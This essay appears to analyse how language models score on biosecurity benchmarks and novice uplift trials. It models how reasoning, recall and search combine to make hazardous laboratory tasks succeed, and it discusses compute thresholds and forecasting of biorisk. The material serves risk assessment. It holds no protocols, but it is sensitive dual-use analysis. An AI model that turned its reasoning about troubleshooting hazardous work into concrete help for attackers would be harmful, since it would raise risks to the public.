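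The answer format also affects the scores. In the harder version of VCT and the pathogen test, each question lists four to ten statements, and a solver gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. If each question has five statements and solvers judge each statement independently, a solver who is right about 74% of the statements scores 22%, and one who is right about 85% scores 44%. A moderate advantage on single statements can therefore double the score, whether it comes from better recall or better reasoning.

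### Virologists overtaken before reasoning models

Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions from their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

Reasoning training can't explain all of this lead. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary chat model from February 2024 without reasoning training, beat the median virologist. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an ordinary model, scored 33.6%, so its lead over the experts' average was more than half as large as o3's.

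SecureBio's explanation is that each answer in the key represents the consensus of a few virologists. A single virologist knows some methods better than others, whereas a model has learned from the writings of the whole field. If so, early success on VCT came mainly from broad stored knowledge. o3 scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a log-odds gain of 0.43, and reasoning training may account for much of that gain. But different companies built the two models, so the comparison can't show how much.

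*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests. Telling a model to think step by step added little to its scores, but extended thinking usually helped models trained for it, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results agree with the earlier finding that prompted chain of thought mostly helps with calculation, and they suggest that training makes thinking useful on a wider range of questions.

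Justen also found that scores on the more fact-oriented tests, including the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP, levelled off first, well below 100%. Errors in the answer keys probably explain part of the gap. The early plateau shows that models soon learned most of what these tests cover, but it doesn't show that reasoning fails to help recall, because scores near a test's ceiling can't rise much for any reason.

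The system card for o1 (a safety report that accompanies a model) allows a rough comparison of the gains on different kinds of test (OpenAI, 2024). On 350 multiple-choice questions about virology troubleshooting from SecureBio, o1 scored 59% by majority vote over 32 attempts, 18 points more than GPT-4o. On BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, the o1 models scored 33% to 36%, 13 to 16 points more than GPT-4o.

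These are log-odds gains of about 0.7 to 0.8. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 0.36 on SimpleQA and 2.17 on GPQA's physics questions. Troubleshooting therefore seems to fall between recall and reasoning, both in what it requires and in how much it gained. The usual caution about comparing GPT-4o with o1 applies.

The gains on two other troubleshooting tests are harder to interpret because the starting scores are less clear. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA with 108 questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 6 to 8 points, depending on whether OpenAI tested it before or after safety training. On 50 open-ended questions drawn from the careers of virologists and molecular biologists, the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, though 11 points is only five or six more right answers.

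OpenAI reports that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, clearly beat GPT-4o on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, even though it scored only 7% on SimpleQA and GPT-4o scored 38%. The test's writers intended the answers to be obscure to anyone without experience in the field. If the test mainly measured recall of obscure facts, o1-mini should have done worse. Perhaps it had learned more biology than its SimpleQA score suggests, but more likely it could often work out which of the listed answers made sense.

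### Equal scores on WMDP

Meta's report compares models that score about the same on hazardous facts but differ on troubleshooting. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is an ordinary chat model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open reasoning model, which Meta tested at its high thinking setting. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Log-odds difference |
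|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 86.4% | 86.3% | −0.01 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 76.5% | 73.3% | −0.17 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.8% | 47.4% | 0.23 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 39.4% | 48.1% | 0.35 |
| VCT, text questions | 27.3% | 40.7% | 0.60 |
| BioLP-Bench | 15.9% | 25.0% | 0.57 |

The two models appear equally capable in biology on WMDP, but the reasoning model leads on VCT and BioLP-Bench by more than the combined margins of error. Its leads on the pathogen test and the molecular biology test could be due to chance, because those tests have only 100 and 200 questions.

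These results are what we would expect if reasoning improved troubleshooting without adding knowledge, but there are other explanations. Scores on WMDP's biology questions may be too close to the maximum to distinguish models that know different amounts. The questions are also multiple-choice, so a model can reason its way to some answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes filtering harmful content out of the training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Either the filter left in most of what WMDP covers, or gpt-oss-120b made up for missing facts by ruling out wrong options.

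Reasoning is not enough by itself, as the results for a third model in Meta's report show. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and specialises in generating code and reasoning about it. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it scored below Maverick on WMDP's biology questions (78.1%), the pathogen test (31.2%) and VCT (23.8%). On BioLP-Bench it scored 17.7%, about the same as Maverick. Either a smaller store of biological knowledge or reasoning habits that transfer poorly from code to biology would explain these scores.

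### Multiple choice, search and unpublished protocols

How models compare with experts has depended heavily on the format of the test. OpenAI gives expert scores for four troubleshooting tests and reports how o3, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and several rival open models did against them:

| Test | Format | Expert score | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 40% (average) | All |
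| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) | All |
| ProtocolQA | Open-ended | 42% (median) | None |
| TroubleshootingBench | Open-ended | 36.4% (80th percentile) | None |

In mid-2025, models beat these expert scores when they could choose from listed answers but fell short when they had to write their own. GPT-4o's virology score of about 41% already matched the experts' average, which fits SecureBio's timeline.

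Part of the difference may come from what the questions cover. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that scientists with PhDs had used in their own laboratories. The scientists wrote three questions about each protocol, and they had to substantially change several steps of any protocol that came from a publication. A model can't have memorised these protocols from the internet, and searching for them won't help. But ProtocolQA uses well-known published procedures, and models fell short of the median expert on that test too.

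Search makes it harder to compare models. OpenAI's models could browse the web when answering its long-form questions about biological threats, but the rival open models Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 could not. A higher score might therefore reflect better search instead of better recall or reasoning. Meta tested search more directly on LitQA, a part of LAB-Bench whose answers usually appear in a single research paper. Access to a search tool containing those papers raised scores dramatically, because the main difficulty in such questions is finding the fact.

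On the newer and harder LABBench2, search helped less when the answer was in a figure, a supplementary file or a specialised database. Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone won't be enough for such work, because models must also find the right document and the right place in it. The 125 new protocol questions are open-ended, involve longer procedures and sometimes require the model to find an error in a PDF of the whole protocol. The model must name one important error, so it can't get credit by listing many possible ones.

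The new cloning test requires a complete design, including every reagent and step, and software checks whether the design would work. Models did much better when they could use tools, and the differences between them shrank. The tools probably helped by letting models run code to handle long DNA sequences. When models had to retrieve the sequences themselves, they did very poorly. Some of the original difficulty was therefore in copying and editing thousands of letters exactly, which is a poor measure of biology knowledge. The test has only 14 tasks, so each is worth seven points.

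*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) is closer to everyday laboratory work. Its 149 tasks come from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. A model has to adapt the protocol and track how each change affects later steps, so knowing the original procedure is not enough. Claude Opus 5 got 59.2%, while the other eight models got between 34.1% and 47.1%. Repeated attempts recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the credit that models had missed, so most of the missed credit was not due to occasional slips.

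### Thirteen models in late 2026

The most recent broad comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an American AI company. It compares Reflection's open model Beam with 12 other open models on four tests from SecureBio. Each model worked without tools and at its highest thinking setting. VCT had been revised by then, and the report uses only the 107 questions from the new version that don't need an image.

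| Test | Questions | Experts | Best model | Beam | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text questions | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% | Joint third |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 61.0% | First |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% | Eighth |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% | Eighth |

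All 13 models beat the expert score on the pathogen test, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. World-Class Biology shows how far models have come since 2025, because they must write their own answers instead of choosing from options. Its research problems require rare expert knowledge, and three of the 13 models also grade all the answers against an expert's scoring guide. The best model scored more than three times as high as the PhD-level biologists. Models' advantage over experts is no longer generally limited to multiple-choice questions, though experts may still do better on unpublished protocols like those in TroubleshootingBench, which Reflection did not use.

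Beam, which Reflection trained with an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning, ranked higher on the virology and pathogen tests than on the two broader ones. This is weak evidence that such training helps most with troubleshooting, because the molecular biology test also consists largely of troubleshooting and routine laboratory knowledge. The ranks are also unreliable. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 61% is almost ten points, and the five best models on the pathogen test scored within one point of each other.

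The comparison also can't show the effect of thinking, because Reflection used only the highest thinking setting. OpenAI and Meta did the same when they tested gpt-oss-120b on biology. The best evidence on how thinking affects a single model still comes from Justen and from Li and colleagues, whose LAB-Bench results were mixed. Developers could easily add to this evidence by running VCT, the pathogen test and WMDP at each of a model's thinking settings.

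### What novices gain on written tasks

A model's score doesn't show its uplift, or how much it helps the people using it, so researchers also compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. The early uplift studies were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and two laboratory pilots with eight and ten participants. It also lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70.

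Two larger studies appeared in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on questions and computer-based tasks from eight tests, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.

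With models, novices' scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with using the internet alone. They beat the experts on both tests. The experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resources except language models and colleagues. Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (a log-odds gain of 1.43).

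The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, novices with models got 25.3% and the best model alone got 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the novices got 42.2% and the best model got 60.5%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with 27.8% for assisted novices and 21.1% for the best model. About half of the novices were unsure which answer to trust when models disagreed, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

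Models did not help novices on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. All participants had received the paper describing the method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the literature to interpreting it. If so, models would mainly have helped novices on this task by finding information that the paper already supplied. But the result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

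### Why test scores don't measure laboratory success

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols or help from staff. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

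The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among all participants, this difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

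Participants with models also got further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them had succeeded than participants without models. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have had no effect or more than doubled the chance of success.

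Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their high scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and cloning tests. Those scores didn't carry over, partly because of the questions themselves. The expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed that something is wrong, selected the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A novice has to do all of this before a model can help, and may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions rely on one.

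Another reason is that practical work requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone work may be an easier way to learn how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. In 2024, OpenAI similarly concluded that o1 could help experts plan but could not replace the hands-on skills that non-experts lack.

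The models were useful for step-by-step instructions on growing cells, but in the cloning task they often produced incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. That task required exact handling of sequences, which was also a weakness on LABBench2. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Better reasoning and tools could improve the models' advice, but would not teach participants hands-on lab skills.

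The trial is weak evidence that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of participants to complete the central tasks without models and 40.4% with them. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results also apply only to mid-2025 models and to people with four hours of training in using them. Those models included o3, whose 43.8% on VCT was the best score at the time. Several open models now score above 50% on the revised text questions, but it is unknown how much that improvement would help a novice in the laboratory.

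## What the shift means for forecasting dangerous capability

Suppose a developer trains a model to reason about mathematics and code and adds no text about pathogens. Could the model still become more useful to someone trying to make a weapon? The argument that it could has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General training, mostly on problems with checkable answers, makes a model reason better in fields that the training did not cover.
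2. Hazardous projects involve planning, calculation and troubleshooting, and some attempts fail because someone gets these wrong.
3. A model can therefore become more hazardous while its knowledge of the hazardous field stands still.

The conclusion follows, but it establishes only that the hazard can grow. How much it grows depends on how often attempts fail because of poor reasoning rather than a missing fact or a lack of practical skill.

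### How far general training carries over

The first premise has decent support. Li and colleagues trained two small models on competition mathematics alone, and the models' GPQA scores rose by 4 and 8 points. DeepSeek's R1-Zero beat the ordinary V3 by 11 points on history questions, although its reinforcement learning apparently included no history.

The improvement varies by field, though. The same mathematics training hardly changed the two small models' scores on hard science questions without numbers. Meta's Code World Model reasons at length about code, yet it scored below an ordinary chat model on most of Meta's biology tests.

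Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability over the period when reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also points out that reinforcement learning, longer thinking and larger budgets for answering all arrived within a few months, so we can't tell from the timing which of them caused the acceleration.

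A forecaster can therefore expect some benefit in a hazardous field from general reasoning training, but can't read its size off a mathematics score.

### What makes an attempt fail

The second premise is easy to accept as worded, since troubleshooting clearly takes some reasoning. But researchers can't run the real project, so it is hard to find out how many attempts fail for lack of it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the central steps of a dangerous task, with and without a model. The difference in their success rates estimates how much the model helps. Hong and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind in an eight-week laboratory trial, and access to models did not raise the share of novices who completed its central tasks. Better reasoning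 might have corrected the faulty DNA sequences that the models supplied, but not the novices' lack of laboratory skill.

Written tests are more favourable to the premise. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the same as Llama 4 Maverick on hazardous biology facts but 13 points higher on virology troubleshooting. The two models differ in much besides reasoning, so this shows only that models with equal scores on facts can have different scores on troubleshooting.

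### Four facts and ten steps

A simple model shows how facts and steps interact. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not measured on any hazardous task. Suppose a task requires k facts, each of which the AI model recalls with probability r, and s steps, each of which it carries out correctly with probability q. If every fact and step must be right, and all of them succeed or fail independently, then

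success = r^k × q^s.

With four facts and ten steps, the results are:

| Change | r | q | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.95 | 39% |
| Better recall | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Better steps | 0.90 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Perfect steps | 0.90 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Better recall and steps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 74% |

In the third row, success rises from 39% to 59% although the model recalls no more facts than before. But the comparison with better recall is uneven, because raising q to 0.99 removes four fifths of the step errors, while raising r to 0.95 removes only half of the recall errors. Halving the step errors instead, by raising q to 0.975, gives 51% success, only slightly more than the 49% from halving the recall errors.

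Improving the steps also changes what limits success. Initially, the model has a 66% chance of recalling all four facts and a 60% chance of getting all ten steps right, so the steps are the slightly larger obstacle. Once q is 0.99, the chance of completing the steps rises to 90%, and most failures come from the facts. Halving the recall errors now adds 14 points to the success rate instead of 10. Perfecting the steps would add only 6, because even perfect reasoning can't raise the success rate above 66% while r stays at 0.9.

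Search can lift that limit. If it raises r to 0.99, success goes from 39% to 58% with the original steps, and from 59% to 87% with the better ones. But searching takes steps of its own, since the model has to write a query and judge what comes back. With one extra step for each fact, the gains shrink:

| | No search | Search with four extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original steps (q = 0.95) | 39% | 47% |
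| Better steps (q = 0.99) | 59% | 83% |

Search helps the better reasoner three times as much as the weaker one. Testing a model without tools can therefore understate how much reasoning training helps a user who has internet access. The benefit also depends on whether search can find the fact, and some laboratory knowledge has never been published.

### When the steps are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can move the result in either direction.

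A model that knows one fact about a laboratory method probably knows others. In the extreme case, the model knows all four facts for 90% of tasks and none for the rest. Its average recall is still 0.9, but its success rate with the original steps is 54% instead of 39%. A forecaster who multiplies average probabilities would underestimate the model's success on the tasks it knows well and overestimate it on the others.

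The formula also assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong, but reasoning models often check their results and go back when they notice a mistake. A model may also find a route that needs fewer facts, or work out a missing fact from related ones. In these cases, better reasoning changes k and r as well as q, so the two factors are no longer separate.

Repeated attempts help less when the model fails on the same tasks each time. If every failure is a matter of chance, a model with a 39% success rate has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But if the recall failures are facts the model never stored, it fails on the same 34% of tasks every time, and the chance over three attempts is only 61%. Further attempts can raise that towards 66% but not above it. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which may take weeks in a laboratory.

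A physical project adds at least one more factor, the chance that the person can do the practical work. If that chance is 10%, better reasoning raises overall success from 3.9% to 5.9%. The relative improvement is the same as before, but a trial with about 75 people in each group would be very unlikely to detect it.

### Whether knowledge is standing still

The argument assumes that a model's reasoning improves while its knowledge of the field stays the same. OpenAI's models came close to this between 2023 and 2025, at least by one measure of knowledge.

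That measure is pretraining loss. Evaluators give a model text it has not seen, record the probability it assigns to each actual next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes the model before reinforcement learning and so doesn't depend on it.

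OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the text-prediction losses of the company's models in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most other methods in AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan replied two weeks later. An AI-written Japanese news summary of that reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists losses for four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's general capability index. The table adds the accuracy OpenAI reported for them on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

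| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 38% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 47% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 62.5% |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the capability index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, an ordinary chat model that OpenAI pre-trained on a much larger scale, gained less than half as much as o3 on the index but more than twice as much on SimpleQA. Recall improved mostly with pre-training, and general capability mostly with reasoning training.

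These are only four models from one company, and they differ in other ways, but they are among the clearest real examples of the pattern the argument describes. The pattern has a limit, though, because o1 and o3 answered more factual questions than GPT-4o, as they would if thinking helped them retrieve facts they had already stored.

Anthropic's models behaved similarly. According to oaoage, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This gives some support to Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training.

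The period of flat loss seems to have ended. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

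How long the rapid fall will last depends on its cause. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break as a delayed catch-up, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then two years of accumulated research took effect at once. If so, the fall might not continue.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. OpenAI says its set of test text is small, and Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens is a separate concern, but that change came with GPT-4o, so it would affect comparisons with GPT-4 more than the break in 2026.

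General capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. For example, the earlier models may have improved mainly by using long chains of thought better, which the loss doesn't measure, and the later ones mainly through pre-training. Capability could then have kept rising steadily while the source of the gains shifted. METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

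None of this shows that models now know more about dangerous biology. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. Even on general text, the loss is an average that rare facts barely affect. If the tokens that state some hazardous facts make up one in a million, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero, its average loss falls by 0.000005. A developer could also filter hazardous text out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and the loss on code would keep falling.

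The newer data undermine the assumption that knowledge in general stays constant, so a forecast for 2027 should allow for improvement in both factors. In the illustrative model, that means moving towards 74% or more instead of stopping at the 66% limit.

### One score for both abilities

The distinction between recall and reasoning would matter less to a forecaster if one general ability predicted scores on tests of both. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and capability indexes use this correlation.

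The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (2025). As the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it uses item response theory, a statistical method for placing models and tests on a common scale. It can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests the model has taken. In its basic form, the method assumes that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D),

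where p is the model's score on a test, C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The method gives each model a single C. If that is right, two models with the same C should do about equally well on every test, whether it asks for facts or for derivations.

OpenAI's models don't fit this well. Epoch AI gives o3 an index score of 147.1 and o4-mini 146.4, a difference well within the uncertainty. Yet o3 got 49% on SimpleQA and o4-mini only 20%. The small reasoning model o1-mini scores 8 points higher than GPT-4o on the index but did far worse on SimpleQA.

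These exceptions mostly involve small models, which have less room to store facts. For large models released at about the same time, one general score may be good enough. Much of the correlation between tests probably also exists because developers improved pre-training and reasoning training over the same years. Two abilities that improve together will look like a single ability until someone improves one without the other.

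For hazardous troubleshooting, the general score may still be a better guide than a fact test. OpenAI found that o1-mini clearly beat GPT-4o on its test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. o1-mini also has the higher index score, but GPT-4o has the higher SimpleQA score. A reasonable method is to start from the general score and correct it for what is known about the model's size, its training data and whether users will have search. The correction matters most for small open models, which people can run cheaply on their own computers. These models may recall few facts, but users with search can supply many of them.

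### Compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute as a rough sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in that total.

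Training compute was a better guide to capability when developers improved models mainly by pre-training them on more text. That changed with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA, while reasoning training probably increased compute by less than a fifth. A threshold based on the number of training operations would barely reflect such a gain in capability.

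Large training runs can also improve models less than expected. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) observed that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest pre-training runs then known, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute. It added that GPT-4.5 probably lacked effective reinforcement learning. The SimpleQA scores suggest that GPT-4.5 did learn more facts from the extra compute, an improvement users notice less than better problem-solving.

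By 2026, frontier models could fall below the higher threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A forecaster who assumed that dangerous models need record amounts of compute would have missed them.

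Pachocki proposes a limit on pretraining loss as part of a set of shared safety limits. This limit would reflect improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations leaves out, but it would not cover reasoning training. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. In the facts-and-steps model, the limit would slow the growth of stored knowledge without restricting improvement in the steps.

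In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argued that rules based on training compute will stop working if developers improve models mainly by having them think more during use. The change would also reduce some risks. The first models to match human experts would be expensive to run, so fewer copies could work at once. Stolen or openly released weights would matter less, because using them to full effect would take a lot of hardware. The consequences are less clear if developers use the extra computation internally and train the next model on the results.

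Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that recent gains depend on ever-higher spending per task. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it doesn't, higher spending alone doesn't explain the gains.

Even if Ord is right about costs, those costs would offer less protection against better recall than against better reasoning. A few hundred thinking tokens, which cost very little, doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA. The gains that need large budgets are mostly on long, difficult problems.

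### Reading a trend from the wrong test

A forecaster who tracks hazardous knowledge with a saturated test will think progress has stopped when it hasn't. For example, Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the general-knowledge exam MMLU in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a rise of less than 4 points. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly is about 93.5%. The gap between the models' scores and that ceiling shrank from 7.1 points to 3.3, or by more than half. The leading models' scores on hazardous biology facts in WMDP have levelled off in a similar way, which is poor evidence that their knowledge has stopped growing.

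Testing at a single thinking budget can also mislead forecasters. If more thinking raises q from 0.95 to 0.99, the same model's success rate rises from 39% to 59%. A forecaster who compares an old model at high effort with a new one at low effort could therefore mistake progress for decline. Using the same modest budget for both can still understate progress, and by a growing amount with each generation, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets. They advise evaluators to report scores across a range of budgets. Scores at the upper end indicate what a well-funded group could do, and scores at the lower end indicate what someone with little money could do.

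The experiments of 2026 showed that thinking can improve recall, so it is a mistake to treat recall as fixed. GPT-5 reliably recalled 61.6% of Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia facts without thinking and 83.1% with it. If a task required four such facts, and recall of each were independent, thinking would raise the chance of recalling all four from 14% to 48%. The change would probably be smaller for specialist facts, but the calculation shows that a model can become much better at supplying facts without storing new ones. In that case, the original argument's conclusion holds, though partly because of better recall rather than better reasoning.

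A fact test can therefore detect some of the change if evaluators run it with thinking on. Running it both with and without thinking would show how much of a rise in hazardous knowledge comes from new facts and how much from easier recall of facts the model already knew.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Few people have recorded forecasts about AI and biological weapons precisely enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

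Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. Tests that the institute ran with SecureBio indicated that o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

The forecast of timing was therefore at least five years too late. Ordinary chat models had beaten the average virologist in 2024, so the sudden arrival of reasoning models probably doesn't explain the error. The experts may have underrated how much broad stored knowledge would help a model on such a test. The forecast of risk is much harder to check, since large epidemics are rare. It also depends on how much a model with a high test score would help a real attacker. Novices in the later laboratory trial got less help from models than the models' scores suggested, so the experts may have overestimated the risk from a model that passes the test.

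Extrapolating a general index would also have produced too low a forecast. Epoch AI finds that the frontier score on its index rose by 6 points a year with ordinary models and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. Two more years at the slower rate would have brought the frontier to 142, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. OpenAI's o1 had passed 142 within the first six months.

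In a late-2026 comment on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was really in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The suggested explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If that is right, a forecaster would do better to ask which companies have yet to adopt it than to extend a single trend line for the whole industry.

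Some forecasters predict dangerous skills from a general score. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) covers three tests of agents, including Cybench, which measures hacking ability. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict the test score. It makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is how well developers choose the tools and prompts. If the trend in ratings changed, the forecasts for all three tests would be off at either elicitation level. An agent can also get better at long tasks without giving answers that voters prefer, and the rating would not reflect that improvement.

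Forecasts of real work based on test results can also be too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a person. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

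The facts-and-steps model suggests how a small loss of reliability at each step could produce a 33-fold gap in task length. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an 80% chance of completing about 223 steps in a row. At 96.8% per step, it has the same chance of completing only about 7. Messy instructions or missing information could easily cause a drop of that size. By the same reasoning, a modest improvement in reliability on real tasks could quickly close much of the gap.
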